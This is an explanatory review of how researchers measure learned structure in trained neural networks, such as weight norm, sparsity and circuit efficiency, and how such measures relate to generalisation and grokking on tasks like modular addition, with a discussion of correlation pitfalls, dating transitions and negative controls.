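# Measures of learned structure in trained neural networks and their relation to generalisation

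## Memorisation, generalisation and what a measure of structure is

A measure of learned structure is a number computed from the internals of a trained neural network to describe how training has organised it. Examples include the overall size of the network's weights and the share of inputs on which a typical neuron is inactive. Researchers want these measures because a network gets the same perfect score on its training data whether it stores the examples one at a time or computes the rule that produced them.

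### Networks, weights and accuracy

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets called biases, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, write the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ as

$$h^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l+1)} h^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}\right),$$

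where $h^{(0)}$ is the input, $W$ the weights and $b$ the biases. The function $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each entry of $h$ in a hidden layer is a neuron, and the value it takes for a particular input is its activation. Once training ends the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every input. A measure that uses activations therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

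Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy is the same share on examples held back from training, and generalisation means performance on such examples. Many training runs also use weight decay, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ is all the weights and biases and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the penalty pulls every weight slightly towards zero, though the effect of the training examples can offset this pull.

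Bertolotti and Cazzola call a solution memorising if its training loss is about as low as that of the true function but its loss over all possible inputs is much higher. A generalising solution has a low loss over all possible inputs. Both definitions concern only behaviour, not what the hidden layers contain.

Training accuracy does not distinguish a network that memorises from one that generalises. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by training an image network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When the training images were given random labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training set but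 scored 85.75% on the test set. Adding weight decay raised this test accuracy only to 86.03%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still uses this experiment to pose the puzzle of why a perfect fit to the data so often does no harm.

### Grokking and the three recurring tasks

Those two image networks learned from different labels, so any internal difference between them might come from the labels alone. Grokking allows a cleaner comparison, because it involves the same network trained on the same dataset, examined at two points in training.

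Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using small tables of arithmetic. In modular addition, the task that later work has studied most, the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and must give $(a+b) \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime $p$. With $p = 97$, the pair 60 and 50 has the answer 13. The full table has 97² = 9,409 entries, which are split at random into a training set and a test set. Each number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input reveals that 6 comes after 5. The network has to learn this from how the symbols combine.

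Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition and about a dozen other operations. Their best-known curve comes from division mod 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Bertolotti and Cazzola divide such a run into a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase. Researchers date the change to generalisation by the grokking step. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) gives a typical definition of this step as the first at which test accuracy crosses 0.9. In some much longer runs, test accuracy falls again while training accuracy stays perfect, which is called anti-grokking.

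The delay depends heavily on the fraction of the table used for training. For one operation, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training fraction of 25–30%, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger fractions, the training and test curves moved almost together. For a few operations, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

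Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most alternatives. Researchers disagree about whether grokking requires it. Bertolotti and Cazzola list three works that find weight decay necessary for generalisation and eight that find it unnecessary. The division run grokked with weight decay switched off, so weight decay is not strictly necessary.

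Two other tasks recur in this literature. In one, sparse parity, the input is a string of 40 signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, whose positions the network has to learn. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 such strings. Its test accuracy jumped from chance to perfect long after it had fitted the training strings.

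The other is a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) kept only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and multiplied the network's starting weights by a constant greater than one. With both changes, test accuracy rose well after training accuracy did.

### What grokking controls for

From the start of the plateau to the end of the rise, test accuracy changes while training accuracy stays constant. If a measure changes over this period, a better fit to the training answers cannot be the reason. The arithmetic tasks also have known rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in many large-scale tasks nobody knows the exact rule, which makes it hard to tell a reusable mechanism from a lucky correlation. For modular addition, researchers have traced the circuit, the set of weights and neurons that carries out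 the sum.

The control is imperfect because a network on the plateau is not always a pure memoriser. Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy on addition was above chance well before grokking, at about the level reached by looking up $b+a$ in the training set whenever $a+b$ is missing. The network had apparently learned that order does not matter, which is part of the rule. On division, where order does matter, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

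Training can keep changing a network after its training accuracy has levelled off. Under cross-entropy loss, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow larger, even when no prediction changes, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. A measure can drift throughout the plateau for these reasons alone, and it will then look related to anything else that changes late in training.

Findings about grokking may not carry over to other settings. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is largely confined to small algorithmic datasets and that producing it on other kinds of data takes much larger initial weights than usual. They also argue that the curve's striking shape is due in large part to plotting accuracy instead of loss. They still see grokking as a useful test bed for general theories. Barez,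 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, note that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative conclusions transfer to the large-scale training of language models.

### Sorting the measures

A measure of learned structure takes a network's parameters, and often a set of inputs, and returns either a single number or one number per neuron. Test accuracy does not count because it measures only whether the answers are right, not how the network produces them.

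Measures that use activations usually start from a matrix $H$ with one row per input and one column per hidden neuron. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) computes more than a dozen measures from this one matrix, so researchers have to choose among them. It helps to sort the measures by their scope, by what goes into the calculation, and by how much the researcher must already know.

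| Measure | What it is | Scope | Computed from | Must be known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Square root of the sum of the squared weights | Global | Weights | Nothing further |
| Effective rank of $H$ | Roughly, the number of directions that the activations fill | Global | Activations | Nothing further |
| Linear pieces | Number of straight segments in the output as the input moves in a line from one example to another | Global | Input–output behaviour | Nothing further |
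| Lifetime sparsity | Share of inputs on which a neuron is silent | Neuron-level | Activations | Nothing further |
| Specialisation | How unevenly a neuron's activity falls across the classes | Neuron-level | Activations | Labels |
| Periodicity | How closely a neuron's weights on the numbers 0 to $p-1$ follow a single wave | Neuron-level | Weights | The task |

Scope matters because very different networks can have the same average over neurons. Mean lifetime sparsity is 0.5 both in a layer where every neuron is silent on half of the inputs and in a layer where half of the neurons never respond and the other half always do. The distribution over neurons distinguishes these layers, but a global measure has no such distribution.

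Some measures use both weights and behaviour. Merrill and colleagues rank the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights, remove those with the smallest weights, and look for the smallest set of remaining neurons that gives the same predictions as the full network. They call the size of that set the "effective sparsity", so a lower value means a sparser network. Effective rank can also mislead, because it can be computed for either a weight matrix or a matrix of activations, and the two results need not agree.

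The same measure can require the researcher to know more about the data on one task than on another. Leon's specialisation score compares a neuron's average activity across groups of inputs. It is 0 when the activity is the same in every group and 1 when all of it falls in one group. For sparse parity the groups are the two classes, so the labels are enough to compute the score. Leon's other task is noisy XOR, in which each of two classes consists of two separate clusters of points and a few training labels are wrong. The groups are then the four clusters, and because the labels do not identify a point's cluster, the researcher must know how the data were generated.

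This requirement limits where a measure is useful. A measure that needs nothing further works on any network, including one whose task nobody understands, but many different computations could produce the same value. A measure built on the known solution is far more specific, but it is available only where someone has already found the solution. Many progress measures, which change steadily while test accuracy is still flat, are of this second kind. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually analyse the finished mechanism at the end of training, derive a quantity from it, and then compute that quantity at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved earlier in training.

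### Structure, solution and cause

When a measure changes at about the grokking step, we need separate evidence for each of three claims: that the network has structure, that this structure is the one that solves the task, and that it causes the good test performance.

Showing that a network has structure requires the least evidence. The measure only has to differ clearly from its value in an untrained network or another suitable baseline. But a network can have structure without generalising. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite Pearce and colleagues, who found well-organised internal representations in models that did not generalise at all.

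To show that the structure solves the task, one has to compare it with what the task requires. Merrill and colleagues tried this for sparse parity. The smallest set of neurons that reproduced the network's predictions had 6 neurons in three training runs and 8 in the other two. A textbook construction computes the product of three signs with 2³ = 8 neurons, one for each pattern of signs, and they worked out a variant with 6. The match is suggestive, but they present it as speculation. That seems right, because a count of neurons does not establish what each neuron does, and a network with only 4 neurons can also compute the product, though training never produced one.

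Even the right structure does not guarantee good test accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, make this exact in a model small enough to solve on paper. Each input has one core feature that determines the label and many nuisance features that are pure noise. The network has a coefficient $\theta$ for how strongly the core feature drives its output, and a vector of weights $w$ on the noise. Its test accuracy is

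$$\Phi\left(\theta / \|w\|\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the ratio grows from zero. Suppose that $\theta$ has reached its ideal value of 1. If $\|w\|$ is also 1, test accuracy is about 84%; if $\|w\|$ falls to 0.5, it is about 98%. A measure of $\theta$ alone would have the same value in both cases. When there are nearly as many nuisance features as training examples, $\theta$ can settle near its ideal value while leftover weight on the noise still holds test accuracy down. The model can grok without any weight decay.

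Testing the causal claim requires an intervention, which many reported results lack. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) measures how prominent the loops are in the shape formed by 300 test points. Over the course of grokking, this measure fell in ten of twelve runs on modular arithmetic and rose slightly in the other two. The paper states that this association does not establish a causal role.

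Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, did intervene, using group tasks, a family that includes modular addition. Before training, they computed a target subspace, a limited set of directions in which they expected the solution to lie. When they confined the network to that subspace, it generalised in 150 steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted its training set. When they removed the subspace, accuracy stopped at a ceiling they had calculated in advance. This is strong evidence, partly because one intervention sped up generalisation while the other limited accuracy, and partly because both acted during training. The timing matters because, as Barez and colleagues explain, removing a component from a finished network shows that the network depends on it at that point, but not whether the component's formation produced the ability.

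A structure that causes generalisation in one network may be unnecessary in another. On noisy XOR, Leon trained one version of a network with all its input connections and another with only 35% of them. Mean specialisation was about 0.72 in the first and 0.43 in the second, but both reached perfect test accuracy.

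## How a measure is compared with test performance

Researchers compare a measure with test performance in four ways. A within-run correlation uses the checkpoints of one training run and shows whether the measure and test accuracy change together. A between-run correlation uses one value from each of many separately trained networks, usually from the end of training, and shows whether networks with higher values generalise better or worse. A lead-lag comparison shows whether the measure changes before test accuracy (leads) or after it (lags). In an intervention, the researcher raises or lowers the measure and checks whether test performance changes as a result.

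The same measure can look good in one of these comparisons and bad in another, and a small example is enough to show why.

### Correlation coefficients and a worked example

Three correlation coefficients are common, all running from −1 to 1.

- Pearson's $r$ is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it reaches ±1 only when the points lie on a straight line.
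- Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks, so any relation that always rises gives 1, however curved it is.
- Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that both quantities put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

If $\tau$ is 0.4 and there are no ties, the measure orders 70% of pairs correctly.

This table gives invented numbers for three networks of different widths, trained on the same task. Each cell shows the value of a measure, followed by test accuracy.

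| Checkpoint | Run A (narrow) | Run B (medium) | Run C (wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 10% | 80, 30% | 110, 60% |
| 2 | 45, 30% | 75, 60% | 105, 80% |
| 3 | 40, 55% | 70, 80% | 100, 92% |
| 4 | 35, 80% | 65, 92% | 95, 97% |
| 5 | 30, 95% | 60, 97% | 90, 98% |

Within run A, $r$ is −0.997 and both rank coefficients are exactly −1. These correlations do not show that a low value of the measure helps the network to generalise, because they are confounded by training time. The number of training steps remaining also falls by the same amount at each checkpoint, so its correlation with test accuracy is −0.997 too, even though it is not a property of the network. Whenever test accuracy rises throughout a run, any quantity that falls throughout will correlate strongly and negatively with it, however many checkpoints are used.

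The last row compares the finished networks. In this row $r$ is +0.98, so the networks with higher values generalise better. This correlation could also mislead, because in this example a wider network has both a larger value of the measure and a higher test accuracy. Width is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher fixes before training. The measure itself may have no effect on test accuracy, a problem called confounding by hyperparameters.

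Pooling all fifteen checkpoints gives $r$ = +0.22, although the correlation within every run is below −0.9. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses the trend within them.

Martin and Mahoney (2021) found Simpson's paradox in real data. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, they analysed about 150 image networks released for a contest on predicting generalisation. One of their measures was the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale. In one of the contest's two tasks, they grouped the networks by depth. Where there was a clear trend within a group, the better networks generally had larger spectral norms, but when the groups were pooled, the better networks had smaller ones. The pooled data alone would therefore have seemed to support the classical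 theory that a smaller norm should mean better generalisation.

### Large studies of finished networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, made the first large-scale attempt to deal with such confounding. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. For each network they computed about forty measures and the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. A positive coefficient therefore means a higher value of the measure goes with worse generalisation.

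Training stopped when the training loss reached 0.01, not after a fixed number of steps. If every network trained for the same number of steps, those that learn faster would fit their training data more closely, and the training loss alone would then predict the generalisation gap quite well.

Jiang and colleagues computed Kendall's $\tau$ over all the networks, and also within small groups that differed in only one hyperparameter. If $\psi_i$ is the average of $\tau$ over the groups in which only hyperparameter $i$ varies, their summary score is

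$$\Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i .$$

In the study's data, for example, a measure that tracks depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth would have an overall $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every path from input to output. The spectral bound uses the spectral norms of the layers. Sharpness measures how much a small change to the weights can raise the loss.

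| Measure | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies | Only width varies | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Weight norm | 0.330 | −0.516 | −0.170 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.240 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.178 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.269 | 0.484 | 0.516 |

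An overall $\tau$ can hide opposing relations. The weight norm's value of 0.073 combines a positive relation when depth varies with a negative one when the amount of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, varies. More dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap and enlarged the norm. Networks with higher values of the spectral bound tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the bound is meant to indicate.

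$\Psi$ does not fully remove confounding. Even within a group, the one hyperparameter that varies may change both the measure and the gap, with no causal link between them. Jiang and colleagues therefore called their score only a small step towards identifying causes.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argued that a measure that reflects a correct theory of generalisation should work in every setting the theory covers, and that an average can hide the settings in which it fails. They defined an environment as a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 against a depth of 3. They trained ten networks with each setting, which gave 100 pairs per environment, and counted how often the measure put the two networks of a pair in the wrong order. They judged the measure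 by its result in its worst environment.

The study covered 24 measures and 1.6 million such comparisons. Every measure had at least one environment in which it gave the wrong prediction for every pair. Most measures predicted the effect of a larger training set well, but in most environments many failed to predict the effect of a change in depth. Judging a measure only by its worst environment is very strict when there are thousands of environments, and some measures did well in a large majority of them. The study may be more useful for what it shows about noise. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded environments in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs, which left only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width. Jiang and colleagues did not filter environments this way, so the small coefficients in their width column are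 weak evidence.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that part of the difficulty is unavoidable for any formula that estimates test error from the training set and the trained network alone. Suppose that networks of a given design can produce every possible labelling of some set of $d$ inputs, and that training uses $n$ of these, with $n$ at most $d/2$. A network that fits its training examples may label all the other inputs correctly, giving an error of 0, or do no better than guessing on them, giving an error of about $(d-n)/(2d)$. The training set and the network can be identical in the two cases, because only the true labels of the inputs left out of training differ. The formula then gives the same estimate for both, so in at least one case it is off by at least half the difference, $(d-n)/(4d)$, which is 1/8 when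 $n = d/2$. The full theorem shows that this failure affects roughly half of the combinations of task and training method that they consider.

Letting the formula also depend on the training method does not fully solve the problem. Gastpar and colleagues showed that if a method learns certain families of tasks well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on all tasks. The solution is to state assumptions about the task or the method. Gastpar and colleagues stress that their theorems can be read in other ways and do not show any particular measure to be inaccurate for a particular task. A measure could still track generalisation on modular addition, for example, but that would not guarantee that it works on other tasks.

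More recent work found that many measures are also sensitive to details that hardly affect the network's performance. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on photographs of clothing, and changed only the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into weight updates) or the learning rate (the size of the updates). With one optimiser, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as they added training data. With another at the same learning rate, it was near 10⁻¹ and neither rose nor fell steadily. Reducing that optimiser's learning rate tenfold raised the path norm to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Test error barely differed across the three settings.

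Zhang and Louis found a similar problem within runs. After training accuracy had reached 100%, the path norm slowly declined with one optimiser and kept rising with the other, while generalisation stayed comparable. A comparison between runs therefore also depends on when the researcher takes the measurement, because the measure may still be changing. They propose that anyone who introduces a measure should report how it responds to changes of optimiser and learning rate, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps drifting once the training data are fitted. They accept that an optimiser can change what a network learns and that a good measure should reflect this, but they object to measures that change when the network's predictions stay the same.

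### Dating the transition

To say whether a measure leads or lags test accuracy, a researcher has to choose a rule for dating each. Truong used a test accuracy threshold of 0.9. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses 0.98 on three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can cross a threshold repeatedly at high learning rates. It dates its signal to the first step at which the signal exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum.

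How far a measure leads or lags generalisation can depend heavily on the test accuracy used to mark generalisation. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, trained small networks on addition modulo 71 and built a detector that fires when the most recent weight updates rapidly become concentrated in two directions. In 15 runs that grokked, it fired at a median of epoch 174 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), about 72 epochs after test accuracy reached 0.5 but only 35 after it reached 0.99. In a much slower run, a different measure crossed its threshold at epoch 527, which was 567 epochs before test accuracy reached 0.5 (epoch 1,094) and 1,000 before it reached 0.99 (epoch 1,527).

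One alternative to a threshold is to fit a curve. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, model the rise in accuracy as

$$A(t) = a\,\mathrm{Erf}\big(s(t - t^*)\big) + b,$$

where $\mathrm{Erf}$ is the error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the accuracy before and after the jump, $t^*$ is the date of its midpoint, and $s$ is its steepness. The midpoint depends on the chance level. In their parity task, guessing gives 50%, so $t^*$ is the time at which accuracy reaches 75%. They fit the same form to the training curve and define the relative grokking gap as

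$$m = \frac{t^*_{\text{test}}}{t^*_{\text{train}}} - 1 .$$

If training accuracy jumps at epoch 100 and test accuracy at epoch 1,000, the relative gap $m$ is (1,000 − 100)/100 = 9. Because the gap is relative, $m$ can be compared across tasks that take very different amounts of training. Fitting a curve to the accuracies uses many points, so it is less sensitive to noise than a single threshold crossing, and a poor fit suggests that the curve has some other shape. In both settings that Miller and colleagues studied, a larger relative gap went with a more gradual rise in accuracy. The method works best when both curves are S-shaped, and they say that it needs extending to runs in which training accuracy jumps immediately.

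When accuracy rises gradually, the result of a comparison can depend on when the rise is taken to begin and end. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...*, give an example. Their measure uses only the weight norm recorded during training. They cut a stretch of this record into overlapping sequences of ten values, treat each sequence as a point in ten-dimensional space, and estimate how many dimensions the cloud of points fills. They concluded that this estimate rarely peaks during the rise in accuracy. It did so in one modular addition run, rising as accuracy improved and falling again near the end of the rise, which looks like a signature of grokking. But among all six transformer runs that allowed a comparison, the estimate was higher during the rise than on either side in only two when the rise was defined as 10% to 90% accuracy,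 and in one when it was defined as 20% to 80%.

Averaging a measure over runs at the same epoch can hide a change that happens at grokking, because runs grok at different times. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) tracks a quantity $D$ in runs whose grokking times differ by a factor of ten. At any given epoch, some networks have generalised and others have not, so the average of $D$ shows no clear crossing of its critical value of 1. When the runs are aligned by grokking time instead, $D$ averages 1.12 before the transition and 0.92 after it.

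Variation between runs also makes it harder to tell whether a measure changes before the transition. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that its alarm has a lead of 574 steps, with an interval from −226 to 2,426. Because the interval includes negative values, the alarm could instead lag slightly. The calculation also excludes any grokking run in which the alarm never went off. The weight norm typically shifts at or after the transition, according to *ILDR* (2026).

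### Runs that never generalise

A measure that changes before every instance of grokking may also change in runs that never grok. Checking for this requires negative controls, which are runs that never generalise. In Xu's modular addition task, networks trained without weight decay serve as negative controls because they fit the training data but their test accuracy stays low.

Xu's detector uses the weight updates from a window of recent epochs. With a window of 20 epochs, it fired in all 15 grokking runs and in none of the 15 controls. Xu then tried other window lengths, with three runs of each kind.

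| Window (epochs) | Grokking runs in which it fired | Controls in which it fired |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 30 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At a window of 10, the detector was more likely to fire when the network did not generalise. At a window of 5, it fired in every grokking run, so a researcher without controls would have had no reason to doubt it. The detector also failed on a different network, in which Xu replaced the squaring function in the hidden layer with a ReLU. These networks still grokked, but the detector fired in none of 15 runs.

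Controls without weight decay differ from the grokking runs in weight decay as well as in generalisation, so either difference could explain why a measure separates the two groups. For example, besides the peak, Karlov and Kravatskiy looked for a brief dip in their estimate around the time of grokking. In 24 of 26 versions of the estimator, every grokking run had a deeper dip than any control. After they subtracted a straight-line trend from each stretch of the weight-norm log, none of the 26 versions separated the two groups. The separation therefore depended on a slow drift in the weight norm, which may well differ between runs with and without weight decay, regardless of whether they generalise.

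A better test therefore includes controls that fail for other reasons. Xu ran such a test on the measure with the 567-epoch lead, which had perfectly separated grokking runs from controls without weight decay. Xu varied the modulus and the fraction of the table used for training, so that some networks failed to grok within the training budget. The measure crossed its threshold in all 60 runs, usually between epochs 11 and 25, whether or not the network later grokked. Xu interprets the crossing as the start of feature learning, which is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

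*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies 466 runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST. Some of its control runs on algorithmic tasks developed the full structure of the solution, but something blocked them from generalising. These runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before they grokked, and no forecasting method could distinguish the two while keeping false alarms to 5%. The paper also shows the value of fixing thresholds in advance. One measure gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation but raised false alarms on new runs under rules set beforehand. Another forecast, which combined several features, passed such a test with 18,000 steps of warning, so early warning is possible in at least some settings.

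In ordinary MNIST runs, the weight norm predicted well when grokking would occur. The researchers then clamped the norm at values at which ordinary runs never generalised. In the clamped runs, a norm-based forecast fitted to the ordinary runs gave a median warning of zero steps, so the norm predicted generalisation only when it was not clamped.

The obvious intervention is to add the measure to the loss as a penalty and train the network to reduce it. Jiang and colleagues decided against this because the penalty may make training harder in unrelated ways, and because ordinary training may already keep the measure low. In that case, the penalty has no visible effect even if the measure matters for generalisation.

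The timing of an intervention also matters. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. A valid guarantee on its test error depends on the size of its weights after training. But doubling all the weights once training is finished doesn't move the boundary, so every prediction stays the same. The size of the weights is informative about test error only because of how the training method and the data produced it.

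## Weight norm, description length and other measures of complexity

A network that stores its training answers one by one should need a more complicated arrangement of weights than one that computes them from a rule. If so, a measure of complexity should be high while a network memorises and fall as it generalises. The simplest such measure is the size of the weights. Others include the number of bits needed to write the weights down and how often the network's output bends as its input changes.

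### Weight norm

The weight norm treats all the weights as the coordinates of one point and measures its distance from zero:

$$\|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}.$$

Two weights of 3 and 4, for example, have an L2 norm of 5. Computing the norm requires one pass over a saved checkpoint and no data.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues measured how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. For each of several norms, they trained the network while rescaling its weights back to that norm after every step, and recorded the final losses. The plot of training loss against the norm was L-shaped, with high loss at small norms, where the network cannot fit the data, and loss close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest point in a band of norms that they call the Goldilocks zone.

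These two shapes suggest why generalisation comes late. A network that starts above the zone fits its training data quickly, at a norm close to its starting norm. The training loss then has almost no gradient left, so weight decay does most of the work of moving the weights. If $w_0$ is the starting norm, $w_c$ the norm of the zone and $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay, the norm shrinks as $w(t) \approx w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$ and reaches the zone after

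$$t \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the wait. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate another network, with weight decay from 0.03 to 1. The number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the number of steps to 95% training accuracy stayed the same.

On this account, the norm falls as test accuracy rises only in networks that start above the zone. Below the zone, a smaller norm goes with a higher test loss. On arithmetic tasks with ordinary starting weights, the norm first grows well past its starting value as the network memorises, then drops below it as the network generalises. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at a small value throughout training, the delay between memorising and generalising almost disappeared. This is better evidence than seeing the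 norm fall during training, because the experiment changes the norm directly. It doesn't show how the constraint works, though. A small norm may simply make memorising harder.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured when generalisation occurred in 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers trained on modular arithmetic. The norm fell steadily during the transition, as expected. Kataria also fitted a formula for the time to generalise, in which doubling the training data cuts the time to about a quarter, doubling the weight decay to about 64%, doubling the learning rate to about 71%, and doubling the network's width to about 83%. Halving the weight decay would therefore lengthen the time by a factor of about 1.6, rather than the 2 expected if the norm simply shrank at a constant rate. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance,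 so these figures are approximate, but that simple picture does not seem to fit these runs exactly.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why a generalising solution should have a smaller weight norm, which the Goldilocks zone does not explain. Larger output scores, called logits, keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after the network gets every training answer right. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm. Training with weight decay strengthens more efficient circuits at the expense of less efficient ones.

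A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so as the training set grows, it should need a larger weight norm to produce the same logits. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its norm should not need to grow. Varma and colleagues tested this with small transformers on addition mod 113. Their pure memorisers were networks trained on random labels, and their generalisers were networks in which the known solution to the task accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. At a fixed logit size, the memorisers' norm increased with the size of the training set and the generalisers' norm did not. The norm needed varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorisers needed a smaller norm than the generalisers.

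There is therefore a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The generalising network should have the smaller norm above this size, and the memorising network should have it below. The sign of the relation between norm and test accuracy therefore depends on how much data the network has. Varma and colleagues confirmed two consequences of the theory, though they did not test the sign itself. They took networks that had generalised on the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. Test accuracy collapsed to near zero when that part was below a certain size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay. They call this ungrokking, and it differs from anti-grokking in that the training set changes. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, and at least six ended with test accuracy between poor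 and perfect.

Efficiency is the ratio of logit size to parameter norm, so the norm can grow while a network becomes more efficient, if the logits grow faster. In a simulation with one hard-coded circuit of each kind, however, the total norm fell as the generalising circuit took over. Varma and colleagues say that the biggest limitation of their explanation is its reliance on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without it.

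### Grokking while the norm rises

If generalisation required a falling norm, no network could grok while its norm rose. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, produced a run that did. The set-up was the one from *Omnigrok*, with 1,000 MNIST images and starting weights multiplied by eight, but Golechha subtracted a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss:

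$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} - \delta \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

Larger weights now reduced the loss. With $\delta = 2 \times 10^{-10}$, the weight norm rose throughout training and the network still grokked. Such a small constant can have an effect because the optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even a tiny gradient can move the weights once the training loss is near zero.

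The result counts against the claim that the norm has to fall, but it comes from a single setting, with a value of $\delta$ found by manual search. The paper also describes the loss inconsistently, as cross-entropy in the text and mean squared error in the table of settings. This matters for any comparison with Varma and colleagues, whose argument relies on cross-entropy rewarding ever larger logits.

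Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report rising norms in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. Their teacher had already grokked arithmetic mod 113, and the student learned the same operation mod 107 from 20% of the table. No network generalised within 30,000 iterations without the teacher, but students trained with it generalised quickly, even with no weight decay and a rising norm.

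This is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because the teacher's probabilities carry information from a network that has already generalised. In ordinary training on 30% of the table, Singh and colleagues' networks grokked with weight decay but did not grok within 15,000 iterations without it.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, go furthest towards explaining when the norm should fall. They replaced weight decay with other penalties, including the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights), which favours solutions with many zeros, and the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices of low rank. Networks trained on addition mod 97 grokked under both penalties. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the Euclidean norm rose while the network generalised.

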